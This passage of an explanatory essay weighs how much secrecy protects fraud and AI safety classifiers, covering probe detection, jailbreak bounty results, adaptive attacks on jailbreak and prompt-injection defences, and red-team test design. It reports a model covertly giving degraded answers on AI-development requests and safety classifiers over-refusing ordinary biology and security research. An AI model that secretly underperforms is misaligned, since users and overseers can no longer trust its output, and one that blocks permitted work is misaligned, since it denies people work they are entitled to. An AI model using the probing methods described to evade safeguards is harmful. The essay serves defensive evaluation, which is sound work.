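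| Decisions a day late | Halving takes a week; 127 probes at once take a day | Every seller waits a day |
| One minute of computing per listing | Halving costs 35 cents more | A minute's wait, longer on an old phone |

Rate limits do little on their own when accounts are easy to get, because a scammer can spread the probes over more accounts. They work better alongside an identity check, which ties the limit to a person. Most honest sellers have to complete the check only once, while a scammer has to pass it again for every lost account. The check is harder to justify on a social network, where some people have good reasons to stay anonymous.

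Nearly three in four blocked listings are honest, so if only blocked sellers lose the deposit, the marketplace would take almost three times as much from honest sellers as from scammers. It could instead keep the deposit only after a reviewer confirms the fraud, but that would require many more reviews.

Requiring computation for each probe is a poor defence against a search that needs seven probes, but a better one against attacks that need thousands or millions. If a rented processor costs $3 an hour, a minute of computation per probe would add $50,000 to the cost of an attack with a million probes. *Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work* (2022) proposes a fairer version, in which the user's computer must solve a puzzle before receiving an answer. The puzzles become harder as the user's probes reveal more about the model, so someone copying it must do much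 more computation, while ordinary users do barely more than before. The scheme is intended for prediction services, where users expect to send many inputs.

Attackers can still build surrogates from public data without probing, but these measures make it harder to check the results against the deployed classifier.

### Detecting related probes

Someone searching for a classifier's decision boundary tends to send many inputs that differ only slightly. An operator can store recent inputs, compare each new one with them and treat close matches as signs of an attack. An advantage of this approach is that it burdens only people who appear to be probing.

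Honest people also send similar inputs. A phone shop lists the same model every day, and a seller whose listing the marketplace blocks by mistake may lower the discount and try again, just as a scammer would. Suppose a detector catches 90% of probes and wrongly flags 1% of honest listings. If 20 scammers each run a seven-probe search on a day with 99,000 honest listings, it will flag 126 probes and 990 honest listings. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2023) shows that the trade-off between catching attacks and flagging honest users is fundamental to this kind of detector, and derives upper limits on how many attacks it can catch.

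Monitoring each account separately produces fewer false positives but misses an attacker who uses several accounts. *Blacklight* (2020) found that an earlier detector caught only a small share of the probes in an attack, which made the detector vulnerable to a persistent attacker with multiple accounts. Comparing inputs across all accounts addresses this weakness, but Zheng and colleagues expect it to cause many false positives.

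*Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) reports that attackers who take the detector into account have also defeated this defence. In tests on malware detection, *MalProtect* (2023) found that attackers evaded earlier detectors of this kind more than 60% of the time in most cases. Its own design, which checks for more than similarity, reduced the evasion rate to about 18% at worst. That figure comes from the designers' own tests, and an operator should expect it to rise once attackers study the design.

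Because so many flags would be wrong, how the marketplace responds to a flag matters as much as the detector. If it closed every flagged account, it would drive away hundreds of honest sellers a day. If it instead asked flagged sellers to verify their identity before posting again, most honest ones could do so in a few minutes, while each scammer would have to pay for a false identity or abandon the account.

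## Safety classifiers on large AI models

A marketplace can give a flagged seller time to prove who they are because it can tolerate a few missed scams. Companies that run large AI models also use classifiers against requests for help with cyberattacks or with biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, where they fear one failure could be catastrophic. They face the same choices about what to hide, with much more at stake on both sides.

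### Where the classifiers sit

Developers train a model to refuse dangerous requests, but people can sometimes get around that training with a jailbreak, an unusual way of prompting the model. A safety classifier is a second safeguard that checks the prompt before the model answers, checks the answer as the model writes it, and can stop the answer partway through.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes how Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, trains its safety classifiers. The company writes a "constitution", a set of plain-language rules about what to allow and what to block. For example, Claude should help with college chemistry homework but not with making the most tightly controlled chemical weapons. A language model uses the rules to generate many invented prompts and answers, on which Anthropic trains one classifier for prompts and another for answers. Anthropic's *Next-generation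 Constitutional Classifiers* reports that these classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, but added 23.7% to computing costs and led Claude to refuse another 0.38% of harmless requests.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the successor, which reads the prompt and answer together because some harmful exchanges look innocent when a classifier sees only one half. A probe, a very small classifier that reads the model's internal calculations, screens all traffic and passes about 5.5% of it to a larger classifier. The final score is 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the larger classifier's. The system adds about 1% to computing costs and flagged 0.05% of requests in a month-long trial on real traffic.

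Anthropic presents the 0.05% refusal rate as an 87% drop from the original 0.38%. Cunningham and colleagues also report a rate of 0.073% for a later system of the older design, and the drop from that rate is about a third. Two intermediate designs refused fewer requests, 0.038% and 0.036%, but cost far more to run.

### Why one success can matter

When 159 scams a day get past the marketplace's classifier, the harm is roughly 159 times that of one scam, and the operator can refund the buyers, but nobody can undo the release of a biological weapon. Nor can anyone take back a model's answer, because the person who received it can save it and pass it on.

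But one leaked answer is unlikely to be enough. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that making such weapons is slow, requires a lot of skill and often fails, so an AI model would contribute most through repeated help. The company therefore designs its classifiers mainly to prevent universal jailbreaks, which are techniques that work on most questions in a field, rather than to block every commonly available fact.

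Suppose a weapons project needs 50 answers and each attempt has an independent 4.4% chance of getting past the classifier. The attacker needs about 1,140 attempts, and the roughly 1,090 that the classifier blocks give the developer plenty of chances to notice. With a perfect universal jailbreak, the attacker needs 50 attempts and the classifier blocks none of them.

High stakes also justify blocking many more honest requests. Suppose one request in a million is harmful, and the developer would accept a million false positives to stop it. If scores followed the same two curves as in the marketplace, the best threshold would be 1.5, which would block 6.7% of honest requests and miss 6.7% of harmful ones. Real safety classifiers separate the two groups better on ordinary traffic, but the same reasoning leads developers to block requests that are probably harmless.

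Anthropic acknowledges that it deliberately sets its classifiers to block some requests it knows are likely benign, which it calls a safety margin. It made the margin much larger for Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, than for any earlier model. At launch, Fable 5's classifiers blocked almost all questions about biology.

### What developers publish and what they keep back

Anthropic has published more about the design of its classifiers than most operators of spam or fraud filters have about theirs. The table lists some of what Anthropic and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, have disclosed, alongside related details that the same documents leave out.

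| Subject | Disclosed | Left out |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber rules | Anthropic lists four categories, from prohibited to benign, with dozens of examples | The full text of the rules |
| Biology rules | Anthropic names blocked areas, such as virology, toxicology and molecular design | The constitution it rewrote in summer 2026 |
| Threshold | Anthropic set research versions to flag 0.1% of a public collection of chats | The threshold in use and the size of the safety margin |
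| False positives | Anthropic reports about 85% fewer biology interventions on Fable 5 after the rewrite | The rates before and after |
| Traffic affected | OpenAI expected "a very small portion" for its GPT-5.3-Codex model | A number |
| Account checks | OpenAI says many risky requests can lead to checks on everything an account sends | How many requests, and for how long |

An attacker could learn most of what is in the published cyber categories from a few refusals. The categories help honest users more, because a programmer can see that Anthropic intends to allow debugging and patching but block the development of exploits (programs that take advantage of a software flaw). Publishing the threshold would be less useful to both groups, because neither can see the classifier's scores.

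Secrecy about the training data probably protects less here than it does in the marketplace, which can learn from private complaints. Anthropic generates most of its examples from written rules, and an outsider could write similar rules. The probe is harder to imitate because its features are the internal calculations of a model whose weights Anthropic keeps secret. Cunningham and colleagues found that the errors of the probe and the larger classifier were more independent of each other than the errors of two ordinary classifiers. A surrogate that uses only text may therefore miss part of what the system detects, though their tests didn't measure how well attacks transfer from such a surrogate to the system.

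Developers have given at least three reasons for withholding information, and only one is about evasion. In its 2025 report, Anthropic declined to describe the weapons scenarios it considers most serious, "to avoid inadvertently increasing the likelihood of attempted misuse". That reason would apply even if the classifier never made a mistake, because the scenarios could give someone ideas. The company also couldn't replace such a secret if it leaked. The same reason doesn't justify withholding false positive rates, which wouldn't give anyone ideas about weapons.

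A second reason is that some of the information belongs to a government. Anthropic built a classifier for conversations about nuclear weapons with the US National Nuclear Security Administration, which supplied a list of warning signs but had to keep other information classified. Anthropic could not hand over users' conversations, so the two organizations tested the classifier on hundreds of invented prompts instead. It caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts and flagged none of the benign ones, and 96.2% of its labels were correct.

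Those percentages imply that only about 27% of the test prompts were benign. If there were 300 prompts, about 80 were benign, and a classifier with a false positive rate of almost 4% could pass a test that small without an error. In use, the classifier did flag harmless conversations about news from the Middle East. A further step, which summarised several flagged conversations together, identified these correctly. Publishing the results therefore let outsiders see how little the test showed about false positives, without revealing any of the warning signs.

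### A safeguard that users couldn't see

The third reason is to prevent probing, which Anthropic cited when defending a safeguard it had kept invisible to users. Fable 5's classifiers for cyberattacks and biology openly passed flagged requests to a less capable model. The invisible safeguard covered advanced AI development, such as building the infrastructure to train large models. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Fable 5 still answered these requests, but Anthropic deliberately made the answers less effective without telling the user. Anthropic disclosed this in the model's 319-page system card, a safety document, and estimated that it would affect 0.03% of traffic.

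Researchers objected within hours, and Anthropic soon announced that it would make the safeguard visible. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces the company's explanation that visible safeguards "can be probed, so they have to be robust," and that making them robust takes time. Anthropic said an invisible safeguard could be narrower, so it could release the model quickly with very few false positives. The company called this the wrong trade-off and apologised.

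Its explanation is that hiding the classifier's decisions prevents probing and reduces false positives for honest users. This is more specific than most claims that a classifier depends on secrecy, and it is plausible because attackers who cannot see decisions must do much more work to find a classifier's boundary.

But each hidden false positive does more damage. A researcher who gets a notice can use another model a minute later, whereas one who gets deliberately poor code may spend a week looking for the fault. If a hidden false positive harms an honest user 100 times as much as a visible one, the hidden safeguard must produce fewer than a hundredth as many false positives to be better for honest users. The published 0.03% isn't enough to tell whether it does, because it doesn't show how many of the affected requests were mistakes or how many requests a visible safeguard would have affected.

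The safeguard also gave users a reason to distrust answers it had not affected. If Fable 5 gave poor answers to 5% of requests for ordinary reasons, only about one poor answer in 170 would be due to the safeguard, but a user could not tell which one. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who works on open models, called the hidden restriction "appalling". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on technology policy, wrote that it strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety as an excuse for monopolistic behaviour.

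### What users see now

Users can now see when a flagged request about AI development is sent to another model. Fortune (2026) reported that developers who use Fable 5 through their own software would also receive a reason. The table compares this with other notices.

| Classifier | What happens | What the user learns |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5, AI development, at launch | Fable 5 gives a weaker answer | Nothing |
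| Fable 5, cyber and biology | An older or less capable Claude model answers | A notice and the name of the model that answered |
| Opus 5 and 5.5, attempts to extract the model's reasoning | No model answers | The request failed |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, cyber | GPT-5.2 answers | The model's name in technical logs and, in some versions at first, a notice |
| GPT-5.6, cyber and biology | OpenAI runs a slower check | A message about the check, then the answer or "This content can't be shown" |
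| GPT-5.6, account with many risky requests | The check temporarily runs on every request | The same message, with no fixed end date |

Switching to a weaker model reduces the harm of a false positive. Someone who asks about a virus for a school project may get an equally good answer from the weaker model, while someone who wants expert help with a weapon doesn't get the stronger model's abilities. The developer can therefore set a wider safety margin than if it refused to answer. Users still need to know about the switch to judge how far to trust the answer. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* shows that when the company began rerouting GPT-5.3-Codex requests, only a test version of its command-line program displayed a notice. The company planned to add notices elsewhere within days.

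Visible notices also show an attacker which requests the classifier caught. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* tells users that editing a flagged message before retrying often helps, which is also what someone probing the classifier would do. To "disrupt coordinated attacks", Anthropic charges for some refusals even when the model has produced no output. The charge applies to biology, AI development and attempts to copy the model, where false positive rates are lowest, but not to cyber requests. Restricting it to these categories limits how often honest users pay for the classifier's mistakes.

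OpenAI slows repeated attempts by extending its checks to everything an account sends. Its help page says that a notice doesn't by itself mean a user has broken the rules, and explains how to report a mistake. But feedback on one answer doesn't immediately remove the checks from an account, so a security researcher with many legitimate but suspicious-looking requests may have to wait for them to be removed.

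### Researchers who need the blocked answers

Some people who trigger these classifiers want the content the classifiers are built to detect, but for a good reason. A security tester may need a working exploit to show a client that a flaw is serious, and a biologist may need to study a toxin to develop a drug. A more accurate classifier wouldn't help much if the dangerous and legitimate requests contained the same words.

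*Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (2026), a post on a personal blog, points to dozens of false positives that users reported on the public page for OpenAI's programming tool. Behnam Neyshabur, who formerly co-led Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, complained that Fable 5's restrictions would hinder research on cancer and Alzheimer's disease. These reports can't be used to calculate an error rate, because satisfied users rarely file reports and some complaints may concern requests the companies meant to block.

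Anthropic accepted much of the criticism about biology. In *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), it says it rewrote the constitution with expert advice, generated new training data and retrained the classifier over several weeks. It reports that this reduced interventions on biology requests by about 85% in its tests. Fable 5 remained unsuitable for professional drug development because the classifier still blocked research with both beneficial and harmful uses.

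For those cases, developers have begun to check the person as well as the request. OpenAI's trusted-access programme for cybersecurity, Daybreak, has two levels. People approved for Daybreak Blue can use some models with fewer refusals for defensive work, while Daybreak Red covers authorised attacks on a system to test its security. Individuals can apply for Blue but not ordinarily for Red, and some of the newest models relax their refusals only for users with Red access.

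Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has three levels: Defense, Red Team and Specialized. Applicants describe their work, prove who they are and confirm that they meet security requirements. Individuals can apply only for the Defense level. Anthropic reviews Specialized applications with the US government. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* describes a similar programme for life-science organisations.

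A verified employer is harder to fake than an innocent-sounding prompt, so these programmes don't depend heavily on hiding what they check. But they favour people backed by an established organisation. An independent researcher may be just as honest as a tester at a large company and still have no way to reach the higher levels. Verification also requires people to give up some privacy. Anthropic normally retains data from its cyber programme to look for misuse, although some organisations are exempt.

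Approved accounts become valuable to steal because they let an attacker avoid some of the classifiers. Anthropic will require Defense users to adopt phishing-resistant login methods by 15 December 2026. It also warns that it may later narrow or withdraw approved access.

### Classifiers that anyone can download

Some developers publish the weights of their safety classifiers, including Meta (Llama Guard), Google (ShieldGemma) and OpenAI (gpt-oss-safeguard). If a company uses one of these without changing it, an attacker can practise on the real classifier instead of a surrogate. The company can still hide its threshold and any additional checks. It can also hide which classifier it chose, but an attacker could try each of the few popular ones.

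Training the classifier further on private examples makes the public version a less exact copy of the deployed one. However, a few thousand more invented prompts may change the model less than the company hopes.

Open weights also let people find mistakes that the developer would miss. A hospital could run 10,000 past patient questions through the classifier on its own computers, count the false positives and retrain it without sending those questions to anyone. With a secret classifier, the hospital would have to submit the questions through the developer's product and infer the classifier's decisions from the notices.

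OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard takes a written policy as input along with the content it classifies, so an operator can change the rules quickly, without retraining the model. But the policy works poorly as a secret key, because an attacker can guess most of it. Two policies against bomb-making, for example, will forbid mostly the same things.

An open classifier can still protect an AI model that people can reach only through a company's servers. It offers little protection if the company also lets people download the model, because they can then run it without the classifier.

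Developers can also share information with each other without publishing it. Anthropic planned to share its approach to the nuclear classifier with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, so that other companies could build similar ones. Sharing within the industry doesn't let independent researchers check whether the classifiers flag ordinary students.

### What outside testers have found

Developers that keep their classifiers secret can still pay outsiders to attack them. Anthropic recruited testers through HackerOne, a company that organises rewards for reporting security flaws, and asked them to find one jailbreak that would produce detailed answers to eight questions about dangerous weapons. Cunningham and colleagues counted a jailbreak as a "high-risk vulnerability" if it produced answers to more than five of the questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's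 answers.

| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older design | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 |
| Two-stage classifier | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 |
| Final system with probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 |

The tests provide only limited evidence that the final system is almost four times as robust as the older one. At the older system's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced 3.7 vulnerabilities on average. If vulnerabilities occurred independently, there would still be about a 12% chance of finding one or none. The systems also protected different Claude models, and some of the questions and rewards changed between tests.

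Results also depend on who does the testing. Participants in the reward programme found no universal jailbreak for the two-stage system, but experts outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools. Government institutes in the UK and US and the research organisation FAR.AI also tested versions of the classifiers. Before Anthropic released Fable 5, its staff, the US government, the UK institute and private organisations tested the safeguards for thousands of hours in total. Anthropic reported that nobody had found a universal jailbreak.

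When someone reports a jailbreak, Anthropic aims to reinforce the classifier within days or weeks, depending on the threat. Its staff can use a language model to generate many variations of a reported attack and train the classifier to block them. A safety classifier can therefore recover from a known attack faster than the marketplace can, because the marketplace has to wait for real scams to accumulate. According to Anthropic, training on these variations helps most against attacks similar to the reported one and less against unfamiliar ones.

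Anthropic has also proposed a scale for rating cyber jailbreaks, and one of its four scores measures how easily an attacker could obtain the method. A public method gets the highest score, while one that a trusted reporter keeps confidential can get zero. The rating could therefore rise when someone posts the method online, even though the classifier's weakness hasn't changed. A developer deciding which weakness to repair first could calculate a second rating that assumes the method is already public.

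## Testing a classifier as if its secrets were known

An operator can test a whole classifier on the assumption that attackers already know its secrets. To measure how much protection secrecy adds, the operator gives the secrets to one team of hired attackers and compares its success with that of teams who don't have them.

### Three teams with the same budget

Suppose the marketplace gives each of three test teams the same 100 scam listings, $5,000 and four weeks. Each team must rewrite every listing until it passes the classifier, while keeping it capable of cheating a buyer. The first team has full knowledge of the classifier, and the second has to train a surrogate. The third sees only what any seller sees and may not train a model. *Wild Patterns* describes similar levels of knowledge and notes that no attacker starts with no knowledge at all, because anyone can tell what a classifier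 is for and roughly what kind of data it learned from.

The results below are invented.

| Team | Success after four weeks | Time and money to reach 20% | Time and money to reach 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full knowledge | 90% | 1 hour, $0 | 1 day, $50 |
| Surrogate only | 60% | 2 days, $175 | 4 weeks, $5,000 |
| Nothing | 20% | 4 weeks, $5,000 | Never |

Secrecy provides 70 percentage points of protection against people without a surrogate model and 30 against people who have one. The 70-point figure is probably too high for casual abusers, unless someone sells them a tool built from the leaked information.

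The costs show how much of this protection is only delay. The surrogate team may still have been improving when its money ran out. If another four weeks and $5,000 had taken it to 75%, half of the 30-point protection would have disappeared.

The 90% matters in its own right because it estimates how often skilled attackers would get past the marketplace's classifier after a complete leak. Secrecy would add little if the three rates were 30%, 25% and 20%, because the classifier would be strong without it, or if they were 90%, 88% and 85%, because nearly everyone would get through anyway.

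The operator should use separate teams of similar skill. A single team that worked through all three conditions, ending with full knowledge, would improve with practice, so the operator would overestimate how much secrecy protects the classifier. With 100 listings per team, chance gives the 30-point difference a margin of error of about 11 points.

### Tests that fail for the wrong reason

The result of a full-knowledge test is only as reliable as the attack used. The usual attack on a neural network follows the gradient, changing the input a little at a time in whichever direction lowers the score fastest. Some defences make the gradient useless without removing the inputs that fool the model. Researchers call this gradient masking.

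For example, suppose the marketplace rounds every discount to the nearest 10 percentage points before scoring it. A phone at a third of the usual price has a discount of 67%, which rounds to 70%. Changing the price slightly doesn't change the score, so the gradient for the discount is zero and a program that follows the gradient stops at once. But a scammer who raises the price by a tenth of the usual price lowers the score by 0.3.

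Weak attacks have misled researchers for years about how robust their classifiers are. In 2013, the designers of a PDF malware detector reported that their most aggressive attack worked on only 0.025% of malicious files. They thought the classifier's complicated internal transformation made it robust. According to *Wild Patterns*, their attack was suited to simpler, linear classifiers. The designers later used Biggio and colleagues' gradient-based attack on PDF detectors to show that detectors like theirs were vulnerable.

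In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from a leading machine-learning conference whose designers claimed they could withstand attackers with full knowledge of them. They found that seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and their new attacks defeated six of these completely and one partly.

The attackers used a different method for each kind of masking. If a defence had steps with no useful gradient, such as rounding, they ran the real defence but replaced those steps with a smooth approximation when calculating the gradient. If it added randomness, they averaged the gradient over many random draws. One defence randomly resized and padded each image. Its designers had called an attack over many such variations "computationally impossible", but the averaging attack cut the defence's accuracy from 32.8% to zero.

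Another of these defences encoded each pixel as a row of yes-or-no values. Its designers had reported 80% accuracy against a full-knowledge attack, but images altered to fool a surrogate, a different model, reduced accuracy to 67%. A full-knowledge attacker can use a surrogate too, so the full-knowledge attack should have reduced accuracy at least as much. The 80% figure was therefore too high because the test attack was weak. Athalye and colleagues' attack reduced accuracy to 30%, below what the same kind of training achieved without the encoding.

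The marketplace can apply the same check. If its full-knowledge team succeeds less often than its surrogate team, the test has failed and the higher figure is the better estimate. A subtler failure could lead it to publish too much. Suppose gradient masking holds the full-knowledge team to 60% when a better attack would reach 90%. Secrecy then appears to add no protection against attackers with surrogates, so the marketplace publishes the model. Once scammers find the better attack, they evade the classifier 90% of the time instead of the 60% the test found.

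Athalye and colleagues listed other warning signs, such as a random search that finds successful attacks where gradient-based attacks found none, or a success rate that doesn't rise when the attacker may make larger changes. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) showed that the signs miss some cases, although researchers had begun treating the absence of five such signs as proof that a defence was sound. An operator that finds none of them therefore still needs to try different kinds of attack.

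### What current guidance asks for

An adaptive attack is one that the tester designs, after seeing the defence, to beat that particular defence. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* says tests without one have very limited value. It recommends including attacks that use no gradient, attacks built on a surrogate as similar to the target as possible, and a check that doubling the effort doesn't raise the success rate. It also warns against following its checklist mechanically, since a useless defence could pass every item.

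*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), voluntary guidance from the US standards agency NIST, also calls for developers to test their own defences with strong adaptive attacks and to measure robustness and accuracy together. For the marketplace, this means reporting the false positive rate beside each team's success, because a classifier that blocked everything would stop all three teams. Vassilev and colleagues acknowledge that testing can't guarantee safety, but say it can close off enough attacks that many attackers would not think success worth the effort.

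In a study of a commercial phishing detector, researchers found 100 deliberate evasions among 4,600 web pages that the classifier had marked as uncertain. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images without calculating any gradients. A test team should therefore try crude tricks before sophisticated ones.

Attacks on language models can succeed much more often when they adapt to the defence. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) tested adaptive attacks on 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections, which are hostile instructions hidden in text that a model reads. Most of the defences had reported attack success rates near zero, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) found a smaller gap. On one small model, averaged across defences, the best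 fixed attacks succeeded 21.7% of the time and the best adaptive ones 41.8%. On another model the gap was 11.5 points. These adaptive attackers saw only the outcomes of their attempts, not the inside of the defence, and the test used 40 cases chosen for their vulnerability. Because the gaps vary so much, an operator can't estimate the success of adaptive attacks by adding a standard correction to the result of a fixed test.

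Athalye and colleagues object to artificial limits on an attacker's computing power, because a defence that takes ten times as long to break is not more robust. An operator measuring the effect of secrecy does care about the attacker's costs, so it should set the test teams a realistic budget. It should cap money, accounts and staff time at what a serious scammer would spend, and let the teams use as much computing as that budget buys.

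The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* asks AI developers to state which attackers a safeguard must stop, and then to gather evidence that it does. It also asks them to retest regularly, since new jailbreaks can make an old result worthless. The institute's later post, *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, accompanies an example of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use.

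### Letting outsiders check

Outsiders have little reason to trust an operator's own test results unless someone independent can check them. Several arrangements allow such checks without publishing the classifier.

| Who checks | What they can verify | What they may miss |
|---|---|---|
| A regulator that can demand records | Whether the threshold, data and reasons in use match the operator's account | Evasion methods, unless it employs skilled testers |
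| An auditor under contract | All three success rates and the false positive rate | Anything the operator leaves out of the contract |
| Vetted researchers | Whether honest people in some groups suffer more errors | Problems in data they can't see |
| Bounty hunters | That a particular attack works | How many other attacks would work, and who is wrongly blocked |
| The public, after a delay | Whether past claims about an old version were true | Whatever has changed since |

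Of the parties in this table, only the auditor would routinely run the full-knowledge test, and the operator chooses and pays the auditor. A regulator could appoint the auditor instead, or require the operator to change auditors every few years. Researchers are usually freer to publish their findings, but they may be cautious if the operator can withdraw their access.

Bounty hunters normally attack from outside, so their results resemble those of the teams without full knowledge. Their results also depend on the reward. If the marketplace pays $500 for an evasion method that is worth $10,000 to a scam business, a lack of reports is weak evidence that the classifier is hard to evade. The UK's AI Security Institute and National Cyber Security Centre have explored how far the security field's methods of reporting flaws can work for AI safeguards.

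Delayed publication is safe only if the old version no longer helps attackers. The marketplace can test this by giving a team last year's model and asking it to attack the current one. If the team does no better than a team with an ordinary surrogate, publishing the old model adds little risk. The operator can also publish a cryptographic fingerprint of each version on the day it enters use, so that anyone can check the model against it when that version is later released.

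Limited access makes outside tests less rigorous and more expensive. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* notes that Athalye and colleagues spent five times as long rebuilding the conference defences as testing them. With the real model, an auditor could spend that time on attacks. But any outsider with a copy could leak it, so the operator may prefer that auditors run their tests on the operator's computers and take away only the results. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, worked on this problem for large AI models through three workshops and consultations, involving 39 experts in all. Google, whose models such access would cover, supported the project.

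### Choosing what to do with each secret

The three-team test measures how much protection all the secrets give together. To measure the protection from one secret, the operator can give it to the surrogate team, supply fresh listings and see how far the team's success rate rises above 60%. That team represents the attackers most able to use a disclosure. Before publishing several secrets, the operator should also test them together, since an attacker may need one to use another.

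The table gives a likely choice for each secret. Legal duties to give notice or reasons take precedence over it.

| Secret | Choice | Test result that would justify it |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Withhold until replaced | Knowing the current one helps the team, but an old one doesn't |
| Score | Withhold from users | With scores, the team reaches 60% for much less money |
| Features that are hard to fake | Publish | Naming them barely raises success |
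| Features that are easy to fake | Share under conditions | Naming them raises success sharply |
| Model weights | Share under conditions | Full knowledge does much better than a surrogate |
| Training data | Withhold the records, publish a summary | Testers can identify people from the records, and the summary doesn't raise success |
| List of known bad items | Withhold, with independent inspection | With the list, the team avoids nearly every match |
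| Decision | Publish to the person affected | Hiding it barely slows a team that checks from a second account |
| Reason | Publish up to a tested level of detail | Each added detail lets more than 22 extra honest listings pass for each extra scam |

A different result should change the choice. For example, if the surrogate team did as well as the full-knowledge team, hiding the weights would do little to prevent evasion, and the operator would need another reason to hide them, such as privacy.

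### The marketplace's threshold

Suppose telling the surrogate team the threshold raises its success from 60% to 66%, while the team with nothing doesn't benefit because it can't calculate a score. If 100 of the day's 1,000 scams come from people with surrogates, publishing the threshold lets through six more scams a day. If the marketplace weighs one missed scam the same as 22 blocked honest listings, it should publish the threshold only if doing so would let at least 132 more honest listings pass each day.

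They probably wouldn't, because honest sellers can't calculate their scores either. The marketplace should withhold the current threshold, show it to its auditor, and publish old thresholds if they prove useless to the test team. But it shouldn't rely heavily on secrecy, because a scammer can find a fixed threshold for $17.50.

A promise about prices would be more useful to sellers. In the two-feature version of the marketplace, a phone listed for at least half the usual price never scores above 1.8. The operator could announce that it allows all such phones, after testing how many more scams the announcement would let through.

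### The marketplace's reasons

To test the effect of giving sellers reasons for its decisions, the operator needs a trial with real sellers as well as a test team. The invented results below compare each kind of notice with sending no notice. The last column compares each notice with the one in the row above, or with no notice in the first row.

| Notice | Extra honest listings per day | Extra scams per day | Honest listings gained per added scam |
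|---|---|---|---|
| "Suspected fraud" | 450 | 5 | 90 |
| "Few completed sales: verify your identity" | 900 | 15 | 45 |
| "Low price, new account" | 1,100 | 45 | 7 |
| "Allowed at 44% of the usual price" | 1,300 | 145 | 2 |

The marketplace should choose the notice about completed sales. Replacing it with the notice about price and account age would let through 200 more honest listings but also 30 more scams, which is well short of 22 to 1. The notice about price and account age looks acceptable compared with giving no notice, because it gains about 24 honest listings per scam, but the safer notice provides most of that gain.

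### Questions for an operator

An operator may be right that disclosure would help abusers without having measured how much. These questions can separate a tested claim from a guess:

- Which secret would the disclosure reveal, and who knows it already?
- Which abusers would use it, and what can they do now without it?
- How often do attackers succeed when they know everything, and how many honest people does the classifier block at that setting?
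- How much does this one disclosure add for an attacker who already has a surrogate?
- Who designed the test attacks, and did they see the defence first?
- Did any team do better with less knowledge?
- How long would it take to replace the secret after a leak, and would the old one still help attackers?
- How many honest people lose out because of the secrecy, and how did the operator count them?
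- Who outside the organisation has checked these answers, and were they free to publish what they found?
- What test result would persuade the operator to disclose?
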